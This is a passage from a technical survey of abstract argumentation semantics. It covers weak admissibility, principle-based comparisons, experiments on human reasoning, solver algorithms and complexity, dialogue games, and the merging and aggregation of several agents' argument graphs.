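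A ring of three gets the same answer as before. If E is {c}, g has no remaining attacker in the reduct, so its objection stands. But no weakly admissible set contains a route, so k no longer needs defending against the routes. The only weakly preferred extension, meaning the largest weakly admissible set, is {a, k}. Surprisingly, k is accepted and m is not, and the traveller concludes that there is no way across when there are three.

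Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre use a graph of this type in *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics* to separate three families of semantics. All three keep the exclusion principle but treat undecided attackers differently.

| Semantics | Routes in a ring of three | Bridge and ferry only | Requires defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | {a} | {a} | yes |
| Ideal | {a} | {a} | yes |
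| Preferred | {a} | {a, c, m}, {a, d, m} | yes |
| Semi-stable | {a} | {a, c, m}, {a, d, m} | yes |
| Stable | none | {a, c, m}, {a, d, m} | yes |
| Stage | {a, c, m}, {a, d, m}, {a, g, m}, {b, d, m} | {a, c, m}, {a, d, m} | no |
| CF2 | {a, c, m}, {a, d, m}, {a, g, m} | {a, c, m}, {a, d, m} | no |
| Weakly preferred | {a, k} | {a, c, m}, {a, d, m} | only against attackers that might be acceptable |

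The verdict {a, k} is wrong for routes but plausible for witnesses. If three witnesses each call the next a liar and all three deny what a fourth person says, a listener might well discount all three and believe the fourth. CF2 would reject the fourth person's statement, because every extension contains the testimony of at least one of the three.

Another drawback of weak admissibility, shown by Dauphin and colleagues, is that a framework can have several weakly grounded extensions, whereas Dung's grounded extension is always unique. They also suggest a simpler semantics that gives the same results on their test graphs. Like CF2, it works through the components in order, but it treats an undecided attacker from an earlier component as if it were out.

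### Comparing semantics by their principles

Every repair has its own counterexample, so arguing from examples could go on forever. In 2007, Baroni and Giacomin instead applied the principle-based method to these semantics, stating general requirements and checking which semantics meet them. Van der Torre and Vesic compare this method to the study of voting rules, where Kenneth Arrow asked which conditions any rule should satisfy instead of testing rules on one election after another.

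Their comparison covers fifteen semantics and twenty-seven principles. The fifteen are Dung's four, the four prudent versions that also exclude indirect attacks, and semi-stable, ideal, eager, naive, stage, CF2 and stage2 semantics. (Eager semantics is defined like ideal semantics, but with semi-stable extensions in place of preferred ones.) Four principles separate many of them:

- **Defence:** every extension defends all its members.
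- **Allowing abstention:** if one extension contains an argument and another attacks it, then some extension neither contains nor attacks it.
- **Non-interference:** if no attacks connect two parts of a graph, neither part affects the verdicts on the other.
- **Directionality:** if no attack leads into a part of the graph from outside, the rest of the graph does not affect the verdicts on that part.

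| Semantics | Defence | Allowing abstention | Non-interference | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, complete, ideal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Preferred | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Semi-stable | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stable | yes | no | no | no |
| CF2, stage2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stage | no | no | yes | no |

The river examples explain several of these entries. Preferred semantics does not allow abstention because each of its extensions accepts either the bridge or the ferry. Stable semantics violates non-interference because one isolated, self-defeating remark removes every extension. Semi-stable semantics violates directionality because no extension contains the ferry once c attacks such a remark, even though the remark attacks none of the other arguments.

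Van der Torre and Vesic list eager semantics as directional but also give a counterexample, which is correct. When the river crossing includes a remark attacked by c, the only semi-stable extension is {a, c}, so the eager extension is also {a, c}. Without the remark, the eager extension is {a}.

Someone using the method to choose a semantics can start from what the application needs. An application that needs a single answer can use grounded or ideal semantics, while stable semantics is unsuitable for one that must always get some answer. Someone looking for a new semantics can pick a set of principles that no existing semantics satisfies, as Cramer and van der Torre did with SCF2.

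The principles also need a justification. Defence and directionality both sound reasonable, but a ring of three arguments shows that verdicts can depend on which one a researcher gives up. Rahwan and colleagues object that the principles, like the examples, still come from researchers' own intuitions about correct reasoning, so they proposed asking other people.

### The first experiments

In 2010 Rahwan and colleagues recruited 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person read short arguments in English and rated the conclusion of argument A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). One set of arguments ran as follows:

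- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: The battery was changed today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery was not changed today.

For six sets of arguments, participants rated A's conclusion after reading A alone, then with B, and then with both B and C. The average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.0 when B was added and rose to 5.2 when C, which attacks B, was added. This supports reinstatement, but the recovery was incomplete, whereas all of Dung's semantics give A the same status with B and C as without them.

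A second experiment, with 47 participants in two groups and four new sets of arguments, compared simple with floating reinstatement. In one set, A is the argument that Cody can't escape by flying because Cody does not fly, and B is the argument that Cody flies because Cody is a bird. In the floating group, C is the claim that Cody is a rabbit and D is the claim that Cody is a cat. Ratings of A recovered about equally well in both groups, and the recovery did not depend on whether participants thought C or D was the better argument. Rahwan and colleagues concluded that preferred semantics describes people's judgments better than grounded semantics.

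The evidence for that conclusion is thin, since finding no difference between two groups of about two dozen people does not show that there is none. With labels, grounded semantics also predicts some recovery, because A moves from out to undecided when B's attackers appear.

### Drawing the arrows first

Cramer and Guillaume, in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, questioned whether Rahwan's participants had understood the arguments as forming the intended graph. In pilot studies, they showed the Dubai materials to 27 students and 14 argumentation researchers. The students judged the attacks that were meant to be one-way as one-way only 17% of the time, and the researchers 44% of the time. Most took the arguments to attack each other. For their main study, published in 2018, Cramer and Guillaume therefore chose arguments that readers had mostly understood as intended.

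The participants were 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. Each saw one set of arguments with one of three graphs. In all three graphs, B attacks A.

- **Simple reinstatement** (45 students): C attacks B.
- **Floating reinstatement** (60 students): C and D attack each other, and both attack B.
- **Ring of three** (25 students): C, D and E attack one another in a ring, and all three attack B.

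The topics were news reports, scientific publications and the precision of a calculation tool, but only the scientific publications topic included the ring. Each student marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed it in a group of three to five, and then answered again alone. The researchers added the discussion because groups do better than individuals on reasoning tasks.

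Most students accepted A and C and rejected B in simple reinstatement, as every standard semantics predicts. In the other two graphs, the semantics give different verdicts on A and B. Grounded semantics leaves A and B undecided. CF2 accepts A and rejects B in both graphs, while preferred semantics does so only in the floating graph. The table gives the students' final answers on A and B.

| Graph and topic | Accept A, reject B | Undecided on A and B | Other answers |
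|---|---|---|---|
| Floating, science | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Floating, calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Floating, news | 67.5% | 27.5% | 5% |
| Ring of three, science | 56% | 12% | 32% |

The wording of the examples may explain much of the seemingly decisive result for floating reinstatement. In the scientific example, B relies on an article in which Smith and colleagues say that amylase is not an enzyme. C cites a Harvard study that corrects mistakes in the article and reports that amylase is a biologically active enzyme. D cites an Oxford study that also corrects the mistakes but reports that the enzyme is inactive. The studies differ on whether the enzyme is active, but both contradict Smith's claim. If a modeller makes that shared point a separate argument, nothing attacks it, and grounded semantics accepts A as well. This example hardly tests Horty's doubts, which concerned witnesses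 whose disagreement makes both of them less credible.

*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of the same 130 students, who had also drawn the attacks between the arguments before judging them. After discussion, they got about 89% of the arrows right for simple reinstatement, 83% for floating reinstatement and 88% for the ring, counting arrows they correctly left out. Across all three graphs, CF2 matched 72.4% of the final judgements, preferred semantics 68.0% and grounded semantics 49.2%, compared with a third for guessing.

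CF2's advantage over preferred semantics comes entirely from the ring, where 25 students each judged A and B. Before discussion there was no clear pattern, with 20 of the 50 judgements fitting CF2, 11 fitting preferred semantics and 19 fitting neither. Afterwards the numbers were 28, 6 and 16. The students sat in just five groups, and members of a group influence one another, so the result is closer to five observations than to fifty. Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have followed the majority. Many students also drew an arrow from A to B that the researchers had not intended, and some may have distrusted A because it cites an encyclopedia from 1962.

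Cramer and van der Torre report that a second study by Cramer and Guillaume, from 2019, also favoured CF2 over grounded and preferred semantics. They also report that SCF2 explains the judgements of that study's participants better than any earlier semantics. Cramer and Guillaume warned in the 2019 paper that people may use a simplifying strategy when a task is hard. An apparent preference for one semantics could then be a way to save effort.

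### Content and diagrams

Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,048 online participants, mostly from the United Kingdom. They wanted to know whether a diagram helps people reason and whether a common bias, the preference for natural things, gets in the way. Each participant saw one set of three arguments. The neutral set was:

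- A: It's not going to rain today.
- B: Look at all these clouds, so it will rain.
- C: Those are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain.

In the biased set, A is the claim that it doesn't matter whether one drinks natural or laboratory-made water, B is the reply that natural things are healthier, and C is the claim that the two waters are chemically identical. Some participants in each condition also saw the graph C → B → A. Everyone rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 5.

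An answer complied with reinstatement if it rated A above B, and C at least as high as A. Between 10.3% and 16.5% of participants complied, depending on the group. Neither the topic nor the diagram made a significant difference. People who picked numbers at random would comply 16% of the time, so these ratings show no sign of reinstatement. Participants who saw the neutral set without a diagram rated A 2.30, B 3.16 and C 4.14 on average.

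People did better on *void precedence*, the principle that an unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one. Compliance ranged from 44.4% to 69.8%. The biased content lowered it, mainly because participants rated C lower.

The study does not refute reinstatement. A is a bare assertion, while B and C give reasons, and a person asked how *strong* an argument is may sensibly mark down one that offers no support. Whether to accept A after reading all three is a different question. Petrović and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that participants may not have understood how C helps A. Each person also saw only one scenario, and a programming error made the groups very unequal, from 116 to 400 people. In an earlier study, a diagram did improve compliance, but participants had first been given a tutorial, so people may need to learn what the arrows mean.

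### From how people reason to how they should

Some researchers took the incomplete recovery in Dubai as support for gradual semantics, which rank arguments instead of sorting them into three groups. Many of these semantics hold that, other things being equal, an argument with fewer attackers is better. *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, by Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021), examined whether the recovery supports gradual semantics. It reported three online experiments, each with 130 recruits, of whom about 100 finished.

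The first experiment repeated the Dubai procedure with two extra sets of arguments. The average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after B and C, which confirmed that the recovery is incomplete. The other two experiments tested a possible cause. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that people in experiments set their private doubts aside, and that seeing one objection brings those doubts back. If so, presenting all three arguments at once should help, but the average was 5.12, no better than before. Telling people beforehand, in general terms, what might count for and against the conclusion raised the ratings at both stages but left the gap about the same.

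Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues still reject the conclusion that "fewer attackers are better". At most, the data show that people prefer an argument without attackers to the *same* argument after someone has attacked and defended it, whereas the gradual rule also compares different arguments. Participants may also have seen attacks in both directions. "The battery is working" contradicts A's premise that it isn't, so each statement can count against the other. A is then acceptable in some preferred extensions but not in others, and Dung's own semantics would lead us to expect a lower rating. The order of presentation and participants' background knowledge could also matter.

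Their deeper objection is that a theory of how people should argue need not match how they do. People often make mistakes when reasoning about probabilities, but that is not a reason to revise probability theory. Likewise, ignoring an unanswered objection would not become reasonable just because most people did it.

This objection is right about norms that have independent support, such as the rules of probability. It is weaker where a verdict's only support is that it seems obvious, as in much of the dispute over odd rings and floating acceptance. Horty, for example, appealed to the reactions of acquaintances. If someone claims that everyone would reject a conclusion, an experiment can show that the claim is false, but it cannot settle whether the people who accept the conclusion have a good reason.

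Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues give data a more modest role. They think a normative theory should use concepts that come naturally to people, so that people can follow it, and that experiments can help find those concepts. Data also matter directly to a program that has to predict or persuade people. Rahwan and colleagues advise such a program not to raise an objection to its own argument, even one it can refute, because the audience's confidence will not fully recover. But this finding is a poor basis for judging who is right, because if every attack counted against an argument, people could weaken any argument by raising silly objections.

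## Computing the verdict and checking it

The participants in those experiments judged at most five arguments at a time, and anyone can work out the river crossing by hand. A graph with hundreds of arguments needs a program. The amount of computation depends mainly on the semantics.

### Grounded labels by counting

The step-by-step procedure for the grounded extension runs fast if the program keeps count of how many attackers of each argument are not yet labelled out. The program labels an argument in as soon as its count is zero. Whenever the program labels an argument out, it subtracts one from the count of each of that argument's targets.

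For the river crossing, the numbers below are the counts of arguments that have no label yet.

| Event | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a has no attackers | in | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a attacks b | in | out | 2 | 1 |
| b attacks c | in | out | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing left to do | in | out | undecided | undecided |

The program never changes a label once it is assigned and follows each arrow at most once, so doubling the size of the graph only doubles the work.

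In an infinite framework the procedure may never finish. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) covers frameworks in which a program can list the finitely many attackers of any argument. Every member of the grounded extension then gets its label after finitely many steps, so a program can confirm that it belongs. But no program can recognise every argument outside the extension, just as no program can tell in general whether another program will stop.

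### Searching for stable and preferred extensions

A program that looks for stable extensions can't leave c and d undecided, so it has to guess. If it guesses that c is in, then d is out and {a, c} is stable. It then has to go back and try c as out, which gives {a, d}. The river crossing needs only one guess, but a large graph can require many.

Many systems hand this search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a logical formula true. Decades of work have made SAT solvers very fast. To use one, a modeller gives every argument a variable that is true if the argument belongs to the extension. Dung showed that a set is stable exactly when it contains the arguments it does not attack, so the formula for the river crossing has one line per argument:

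- a
- b ↔ ¬a
- c ↔ ¬b ∧ ¬d
- d ↔ ¬c

The first two lines make a true and b false. Exactly one of c and d must then be true, so the formula has two solutions, {a, c} and {a, d}. If the bridge, the ferry and the ford attack one another in a ring, the last lines become c ↔ ¬b ∧ ¬g, d ↔ ¬c and g ↔ ¬d. No truth values satisfy the whole formula, so the solver reports that there is no stable extension.

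Preferred extensions take more than one request. Charwat, Dvořák and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for solving reasoning problems in abstract argumentation*, describe a formula whose solutions are the admissible sets. For each argument x, it states that if x is true, then all its attackers are false and some true argument attacks each of them. For the river this simplifies to ¬b, c → a and ¬(c ∧ d), which has the five admissible sets as its solutions. The program then makes a series of requests:

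1. Find any admissible set. Suppose the solver returns {d}.
2. Find one that contains d and something else. The solver returns {a, d}.
3. Find one that contains a, d and something else. None exists, so {a, d} is preferred.
4. Find one that contains an argument outside {a, d}. The solver returns {a, c}, and another request shows that nothing can be added to it.
5. Find one that contains an argument outside {a, d} and an argument outside {a, c}. None exists, so the list is complete.

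To test whether a belongs to every preferred extension, the program looks for one that does not contain a. The largest admissible set without a is {d}, but {a, d} is also admissible, so {d} is not preferred. No other candidate remains, so a belongs to every preferred extension. The system CEGARTIX works this way. In the worst case, the number of requests grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

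### Dung's two clauses

In 1995 Dung had already shown that a logic program can do the whole evaluation in two clauses:

```
acc(X)    ← not defeat(X)
defeat(X) ← attack(Y, X), acc(Y)
```

Dung's logic program has two clauses. An argument is acceptable if it is not defeated, and it is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it. A list of facts describes the graph: attack(a, b), attack(b, c), attack(c, d) and attack(d, c). Dung proved that the stable models of the combined program correspond to the stable extensions and that its well-founded model corresponds to the grounded extension. The two clauses therefore serve both semantics, depending on how one interprets the program, and they stay the same for every graph. Dung divided an argumentation system into one unit that generates arguments and attacks and another that processes them, and the two clauses make up the whole second unit.

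Answer-set solvers are programs that compute stable models, in a richer language than the one Dung used. They grew out of logic programming in general, but the argumentation systems that run on them keep Dung's design of fixed rules plus a list of facts. ASPARTIX, the best known, finds admissible sets with five rules:

```
in(X)       ← arg(X), not out(X)
out(X)      ← arg(X), not in(X)
            ← in(X), in(Y), attack(X, Y)
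defeated(X) ← in(Y), attack(Y, X)
            ← in(X), attack(Y, X), not defeated(Y)
```

A rule with nothing before the arrow forbids whatever comes after it. The first two rules guess a set, the third is the exclusion principle, and the last two require defence. For preferred extensions, a modeller can add one statement that makes the solver keep the "out" part as small as possible. Solvers of this kind also require each variable to appear in some condition without "not", so they would reject Dung's first clause as he wrote it but accept it once arg(X) is added.

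### Why some verdicts are harder than others

Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, collect what researchers have proved about the difficulty of each question.

| Semantics | Does some extension contain x? | Do all extensions contain x? | Is this set an extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete | in L |
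| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | in L |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Problems in P have a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Problems in L can also be solved with very little memory. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every no answer has one. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

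The grounded extension is easy to compute because the program labels an argument only when the existing labels force it to, so it never has to guess. Skeptical acceptance under complete semantics is just as easy to compute, because exactly the same arguments are accepted.

For credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, a yes answer has a short proof, namely an admissible set that contains the argument. There is no need to check that the set is as large as possible, because some preferred extension contains it anyway. The difficulty lies in finding the set. Dvořák and Dunne show this by turning any logical formula into a graph. Suppose a host wants at least one of Ivan and Mina to come to dinner, and at least one of them to stay away. The graph contains

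- two arguments for each guest, "comes" and "stays away", which attack each other;
- an argument that nobody comes, which both "comes" arguments attack;
- an argument that nobody stays away, which both "stays away" arguments attack;
- an argument that the plan works, which the previous two attack.

An admissible set that contains the last argument must attack both of its attackers, and it can't include both the argument that a guest comes and the argument that the same guest stays away. These sets correspond exactly to the workable guest lists. A fast test for credulous acceptance would therefore solve any such puzzle quickly, even one with hundreds of guests and conditions, and this means it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

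Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder because even a counterexample may be hard to check. To show that some preferred extension lacks x, a program must search for an admissible set without x and, for each candidate, search again to rule out any larger admissible set that contains it. Under stable semantics the second search is unnecessary, because a program can confirm that a set is stable just by checking the arrows.

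### Tens, thousands and millions of arguments

These results describe the worst case, and they hardly matter for graphs of a few dozen arguments. A machine that tests a trillion sets per second would check all the subsets of 30 arguments in about a millisecond, but it would need about 40 billion years for 100 arguments.

Every graph in the latest International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) had at least 100 arguments. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, describes the set-up. The organisers chose 322 graphs and gave each solver 20 minutes per question. They picked the arguments to ask about at random, but left out unattacked and self-attacking ones because their status is obvious. A solver's score is its average time in seconds, with each failure counted as 2,400 seconds. Wallner's *ICCMA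 2025* announced the final results in February 2026, and ICCMA's *Results and Data* gives the scores. Dividing a score by 2,400 gives an upper limit on the share of questions that the solver failed to answer.

| Task | Best solver | Score | Failures, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous, stable | Fudge | 72.9 | 3.0% |
| Credulous, preferred | mu-toksia | 88.2 | 3.7% |
| Find one preferred extension | Fudge | 97.7 | 4.1% |
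| Skeptical, stable | Fudge | 103.2 | 4.3% |
| Skeptical, preferred | mu-toksia | 127.2 | 5.3% |

The order of difficulty roughly matches the theory, but the gaps are small. On these graphs, the question in the harder complexity class took only about 40 seconds longer on average than its credulous counterpart. Fudge and mu-toksia both rely on SAT solvers, as do the other two programs that competed in all five tasks.

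A graph with hundreds or a few thousand arguments is usually manageable under any of the four semantics, though no one can guarantee an answer in advance. The graph's shape matters as much as its size. If it has no cycles, the grounded labelling decides every argument. According to Charwat and colleagues, the running times of some algorithms depend mainly on *tree-width*, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, so a large graph with small tree-width can be easier than a small, tangled one.

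The counting procedure still takes seconds on a graph with a million arguments and a few million arrows. ICCMA dropped grounded semantics from its tasks in 2021. The other semantics are practical at this scale only if the grounded labelling leaves few arguments undecided, or if the undecided ones form many small disputes that a program can solve separately. Building the graph may well take more work than evaluating it, because someone has to find the arrows among a trillion ordered pairs of arguments.

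### Certificates

Solvers make mistakes. ICCMA marks one entrant's results for stable extensions as containing errors, and in the track on changing graphs two solvers gave different answers on one case. A user who doesn't trust a solver can ask for a certificate, which makes the verdict quick to check.

The admissible set {a, c} is the certificate that c is credulously accepted. To check it, the traveller only has to look at the arrows into a and c and the replies to them, whatever method the solver used.

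The same set certifies that d is not in every preferred extension. Some preferred extension contains {a, c}, and it can't also contain d because c attacks d. ICCMA accepts certificates of both kinds. Any strongly admissible set that contains an argument certifies that the argument is in the grounded extension.

A verdict that no admissible set contains an argument is harder to certify, because pointing at one set is not enough. In the river example, b is an easy case because a attacks it and nothing attacks a. In general, the solver has to supply a step-by-step proof that the formula has no solution, which can be enormous and which a traveller could not read. Apostolakis and colleagues used such proofs to check the competition's answers.

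### Having the last word

A certificate shows that a verdict is right, but it is only a list of arguments, which is a poor explanation. Caminada describes discussion games that explain a verdict as a debate between a proponent, who starts with the disputed argument, and an opponent. The players take turns attacking one of the other side's arguments, and whoever makes the last move wins. The rules about repetition determine which semantics the game matches.

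In the game for preferred semantics, the opponent may attack any of the proponent's earlier arguments but may not repeat a move. The proponent must answer the opponent's latest argument, and may repeat their own arguments but not use the opponent's. For example, the proponent opens with the bridge (c). The opponent objects that a notice closes it, and the proponent answers that the notice has lapsed (a). The opponent then plays the ferry (d), and the proponent answers with c again. The opponent has no moves left, so the proponent wins. The proponent's arguments, a and c, form the admissible set that certifies the verdict. Caminada proves that the proponent can win this game exactly when some admissible set contains the opening argument.

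In a ring of three routes, c → d → g → c, the proponent loses. The opponent answers c with the ford, g, and the proponent has to reply with the ferry, d. The opponent then attacks d with c, the proponent's own opening argument. Only g attacks c, and the opponent has already played g. Caminada uses a discussion like this to argue against CF2, which accepts each member of such a ring in some extension. He thinks an argument should not be called justified if its supporter has to contradict themselves to defend it.

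In the grounded game, unlike the preferred game, the opponent may repeat moves and the proponent may not. The opponent must also attack the proponent's latest argument. If the proponent opens with c, the opponent plays d, and the only reply is c, which the proponent has already used. The proponent loses, as it should, because c is not in the grounded extension. Once the fisherman reports that the ferry is not running, the proponent can answer the notice with a and the ferry with f, and so wins whichever one the opponent plays. To prove that an argument is in the grounded extension, the proponent needs a winning answer to every possible attack. A tie like the one between c and d therefore favours the proponent in the preferred game and the opponent in the grounded game.

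These games test one argument without computing a whole extension. Soto, Cohen and colleagues, in *A Principle-based Framework for Analyzing Dialogue Game-based Semantics*, also show how to shorten the resulting explanations. They draw all possible discussions as a tree and mark an argument as undefeated if every reply to it is defeated. They then remove the branches that don't affect the mark of the opening argument. For example, if a rejected argument has two attackers and a third argument refutes one of them, the explanation needs to mention only the other attacker.

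### What made the difference

The simplest way to find out what would change the verdict is the *but-for* test, which checks whether the argument would still be accepted without the supposed cause. If a were out, b would be in and c would be out, so the traveller can choose the bridge only because the notice has lapsed.

*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) shows that this test can miss causes. In a simplified version of the paper's example, we leave out the ferry and add an argument u: nobody has checked the notice, and travellers may ignore an unchecked notice. So u attacks b. Agent 3 has checked the notice, so a attacks both u and b. The traveller accepts a and c and rejects b and u. If a were out, u would be in and would defeat b, so c would still be accepted. By the but-for test, agent 3's news (a) did not matter, although it is the only argument that actually defeats b.

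Liu and colleagues borrow a remedy from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. For each argument, they write an equation that gives its label from the labels of its attackers, using the rules for complete labellings. To test whether an argument is a cause, they replace its equation with a fixed label and solve the other equations again. They may also hold other arguments at their actual labels. With u held at its actual label, out, changing a to out makes b in and c out, so a counts as a cause.

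The method can also change several labels at once. Suppose agent 3 and a ranger each report that the notice has lapsed. Removing either report alone leaves the verdict unchanged, but removing both changes it to "the bridge is closed". In graphs with cycles, the equations can have several solutions, so Liu and colleagues define a strong version of the test, which considers every solution, and a weak version, which needs only one.

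A traveller who wonders whether the bridge would still be a good choice if agent 3 were wrong should use the but-for test, which correctly shows that it would. Holding u out doesn't help here, because u would apply if nobody had checked the notice. The refined test is for finding which argument was responsible for the verdict, for example to decide whom to thank or blame.

### Too many extensions

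A solver may also return more extensions than anyone can read. A framework of 40 arguments, split into 20 separate pairs whose members attack each other, has 2²⁰ preferred extensions, which is more than a million. Credulous and skeptical acceptance summarise these extensions argument by argument, but they don't show how much whole extensions differ.

Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, measure the distance between two extensions by counting the arguments that belong to exactly one of them. In their medical example, a doctor can start treatment X, start treatment Y or wait. There are three stable extensions:

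- start X, because it has strong short-term benefits and Y's effectiveness needs more testing;
- start Y, because it has fewer side effects and X's long-term risks need evaluation;
- wait, because X's risks need evaluation and Y's effectiveness needs more testing.

The two treatments are 6 apart, since they share no argument. Waiting is 4 away from each, because it shares one reason with X and another with Y. A doctor seeking a compromise might therefore start with waiting, although all three options are equally acceptable under stable semantics.

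With this measure, a program can look for two extensions that are far apart and show only those. Deciding whether a graph has two stable extensions at least a given distance apart is NP-complete, so in theory it is no harder than credulous acceptance. Fichte and colleagues have built a prototype with an answer-set solver. For the twenty ties, which have a million extensions, the program would only need to show one pair that disagrees on every tie.

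Fichte and colleagues read a small distance as near-consensus, but in the river crossing the extensions {a, c} and {a, d} are only 2 apart and support different routes. The distance gives every argument the same weight, so a disagreement about the main decision counts no more than one about a detail. It also depends on how the modeller divided the reasons into arguments. If agent 2 gave three reasons for the ferry and the modeller made each one an argument, the distance would double to 4 without any change in the dispute. A safer summary would begin with what every extension accepts, here that the notice has lapsed, and then compare the extensions only on the arguments that recommend an action.

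## Combining the arguments of several agents

The solvers in the previous section start from a single graph. In the river example, the traveller drew that graph from the advice of three agents, each of whom may know only part of it. Suppose agent 1 knows only the two routes, agent 2 knows the routes and the closure notice, and agent 3 knows only that there was a notice and that it has lapsed.

| Agent | Graph | Labels under grounded semantics |
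|---|---|---|
| 1 | c ↔ d | c and d undecided |
| 2 | b → c, c ↔ d | b and d in, c out |
| 3 | a → b | a in, b out |
| All three graphs merged | a → b → c ↔ d | a in, b out, c and d undecided |

The traveller can either merge the graphs and evaluate the result, or let each agent evaluate its own graph and then combine the verdicts. Here the two methods give different results. Combining the verdicts favours the ferry, because only agent 2 has a definite opinion about the routes. But agent 2 rejects the bridge because of the notice, which agent 3 knows has lapsed. Merging the graphs takes the lapse into account, and the routes tie.

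Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007) use a similar example in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* to argue against voting on verdicts. They object that agents who know different arguments are choosing among different options. A vote also ignores the attacks, which often contain the information needed to settle the matter.

### Merging the graphs

The simplest way to merge graphs is to include every arrow that any agent draws. This works in the river example because agents who know the same two arguments agree on the arrows between them. When agents disagree, the method does not count the judgement of those who know both arguments and draw no arrow. If 999 agents think that one argument does not attack another and a single agent thinks that it does, the merged graph still contains the attack.

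Coste-Marquis and colleagues therefore allow three views on each possible arrow: attack, no attack and don't know. Their method has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add the missing arguments to each agent's graph. For arrows that the agent had no view on, the agent adopts the view of those who know both arguments if they all agree, and otherwise answers "don't know". If nobody knows both arguments, there is no arrow.
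2. **Merge.** Find the graph or graphs closest to all the expanded graphs. Each arrow on which a candidate graph contradicts an agent adds 1 to the distance between them, and each "don't know" adds ½.
3. **Accept.** Evaluate the resulting graphs, and decide which arguments are acceptable across them.

Suppose agent 2 has heard argument a but denies that it attacks b, because a stranger's word cannot count against an official notice, while agent 3 insists that it does. Agent 1 has heard of neither argument and answers "don't know". Whether or not a graph includes the attack, its distance is 1 from the agent who disagrees with it, 0 from the agent who agrees, and ½ from agent 1. Both graphs therefore have a total distance of 1½, so merging keeps both.

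The preferred extensions are {a, c} and {a, d} with the arrow, and {a, b, d} without it. Both graphs have an extension that contains d, so the ferry is acceptable whoever is right about the notice. This is a better reason to take the ferry than agent 2's opinion alone. Only the graph with the arrow has an extension that contains c. If a ranger who knows both arguments sides with agent 3, the totals become 1½ with the arrow and 2½ without it, so only the graph with the arrow remains.

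If all the agents know the same arguments, adding up the distances amounts to a majority vote on each arrow. Another option is to minimise the largest distance, so that no agent ends up far from the result. With the 999 agents and the single dissenter, the largest distance is 1 with or without the arrow. The method therefore accepts both graphs, and one agent can prevent a decision about the arrow. A refinement breaks such ties by comparing the second-largest distance, then the third-largest, and so on, which removes the arrow again.

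With any of these ways of combining distances, an arrow that someone draws and nobody disputes appears in every merged graph. Unanimous verdicts can still change. Suppose there is no ferry, and let h be the argument that the news about the lapsed notice concerned a different bridge, so h attacks a. One adviser knows a, b and c, and accepts the bridge because a defeats b. Another knows a, c and h, and accepts the bridge, having heard no objection to it. The merged graph is h → a → b → c, in which h and b are in and a and c are out, so the bridge is rejected even though both advisers recommended it. This is the right result, because neither adviser knew all four arguments.

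### Voting on labels

Merging doesn't help agents who already share a graph but take different positions on it. Suppose all three agents know the whole river graph and k, the earlier argument that the traveller will not get across tonight. Both routes attack k. The resulting graph has three complete labellings, and each agent holds a different one.

| | a | b | c | d | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
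| Agent 1 | in | out | in | out | out |
| Agent 2 | in | out | out | in | out |
| Agent 3 | in | out | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Majority | in | out | none | none | out |

Each agent's position is reasonable, but taking the majority view on each argument produces a position that is not. Two of the three agents reject k, but they accept different arguments against it, so neither of those arguments has a majority. The group therefore rejects k without accepting any argument against it, which no complete labelling allows.

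Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé studied the rule that gives each argument its most popular label. The rule works on some graphs. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) describes a murder case with three arguments. One is that the court should presume the suspect innocent. Evidence that the suspect was at the crime scene attacks this argument and conflicts with evidence that the suspect was at a party. This graph also has three complete labellings, but each argument has a different label in each of them. A vote on any one argument is therefore a vote on the whole position, and the winning position is always reasonable. Problems arise when people agree on a label for different reasons, as agents 1 and 2 do about k.

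The problem also occurs outside argumentation. Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, imagine three European leaders who agree to bail out a bank if and only if its survival is critical and nationalising it is legal. One leader denies that it is legal, another denies that it is critical, and the third accepts both. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the bailout. If each claim and its negation are represented as arguments in a graph, each leader's position is admissible but the majority's is not.

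No better voting rule can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose a group wants a rule that meets four demands:

- The group's labels always form a complete labelling.
- If all members give an argument the same label, so does the group.
- All members count equally.
- The group's label for an argument depends only on the members' labels for that argument, in the same way for every argument.

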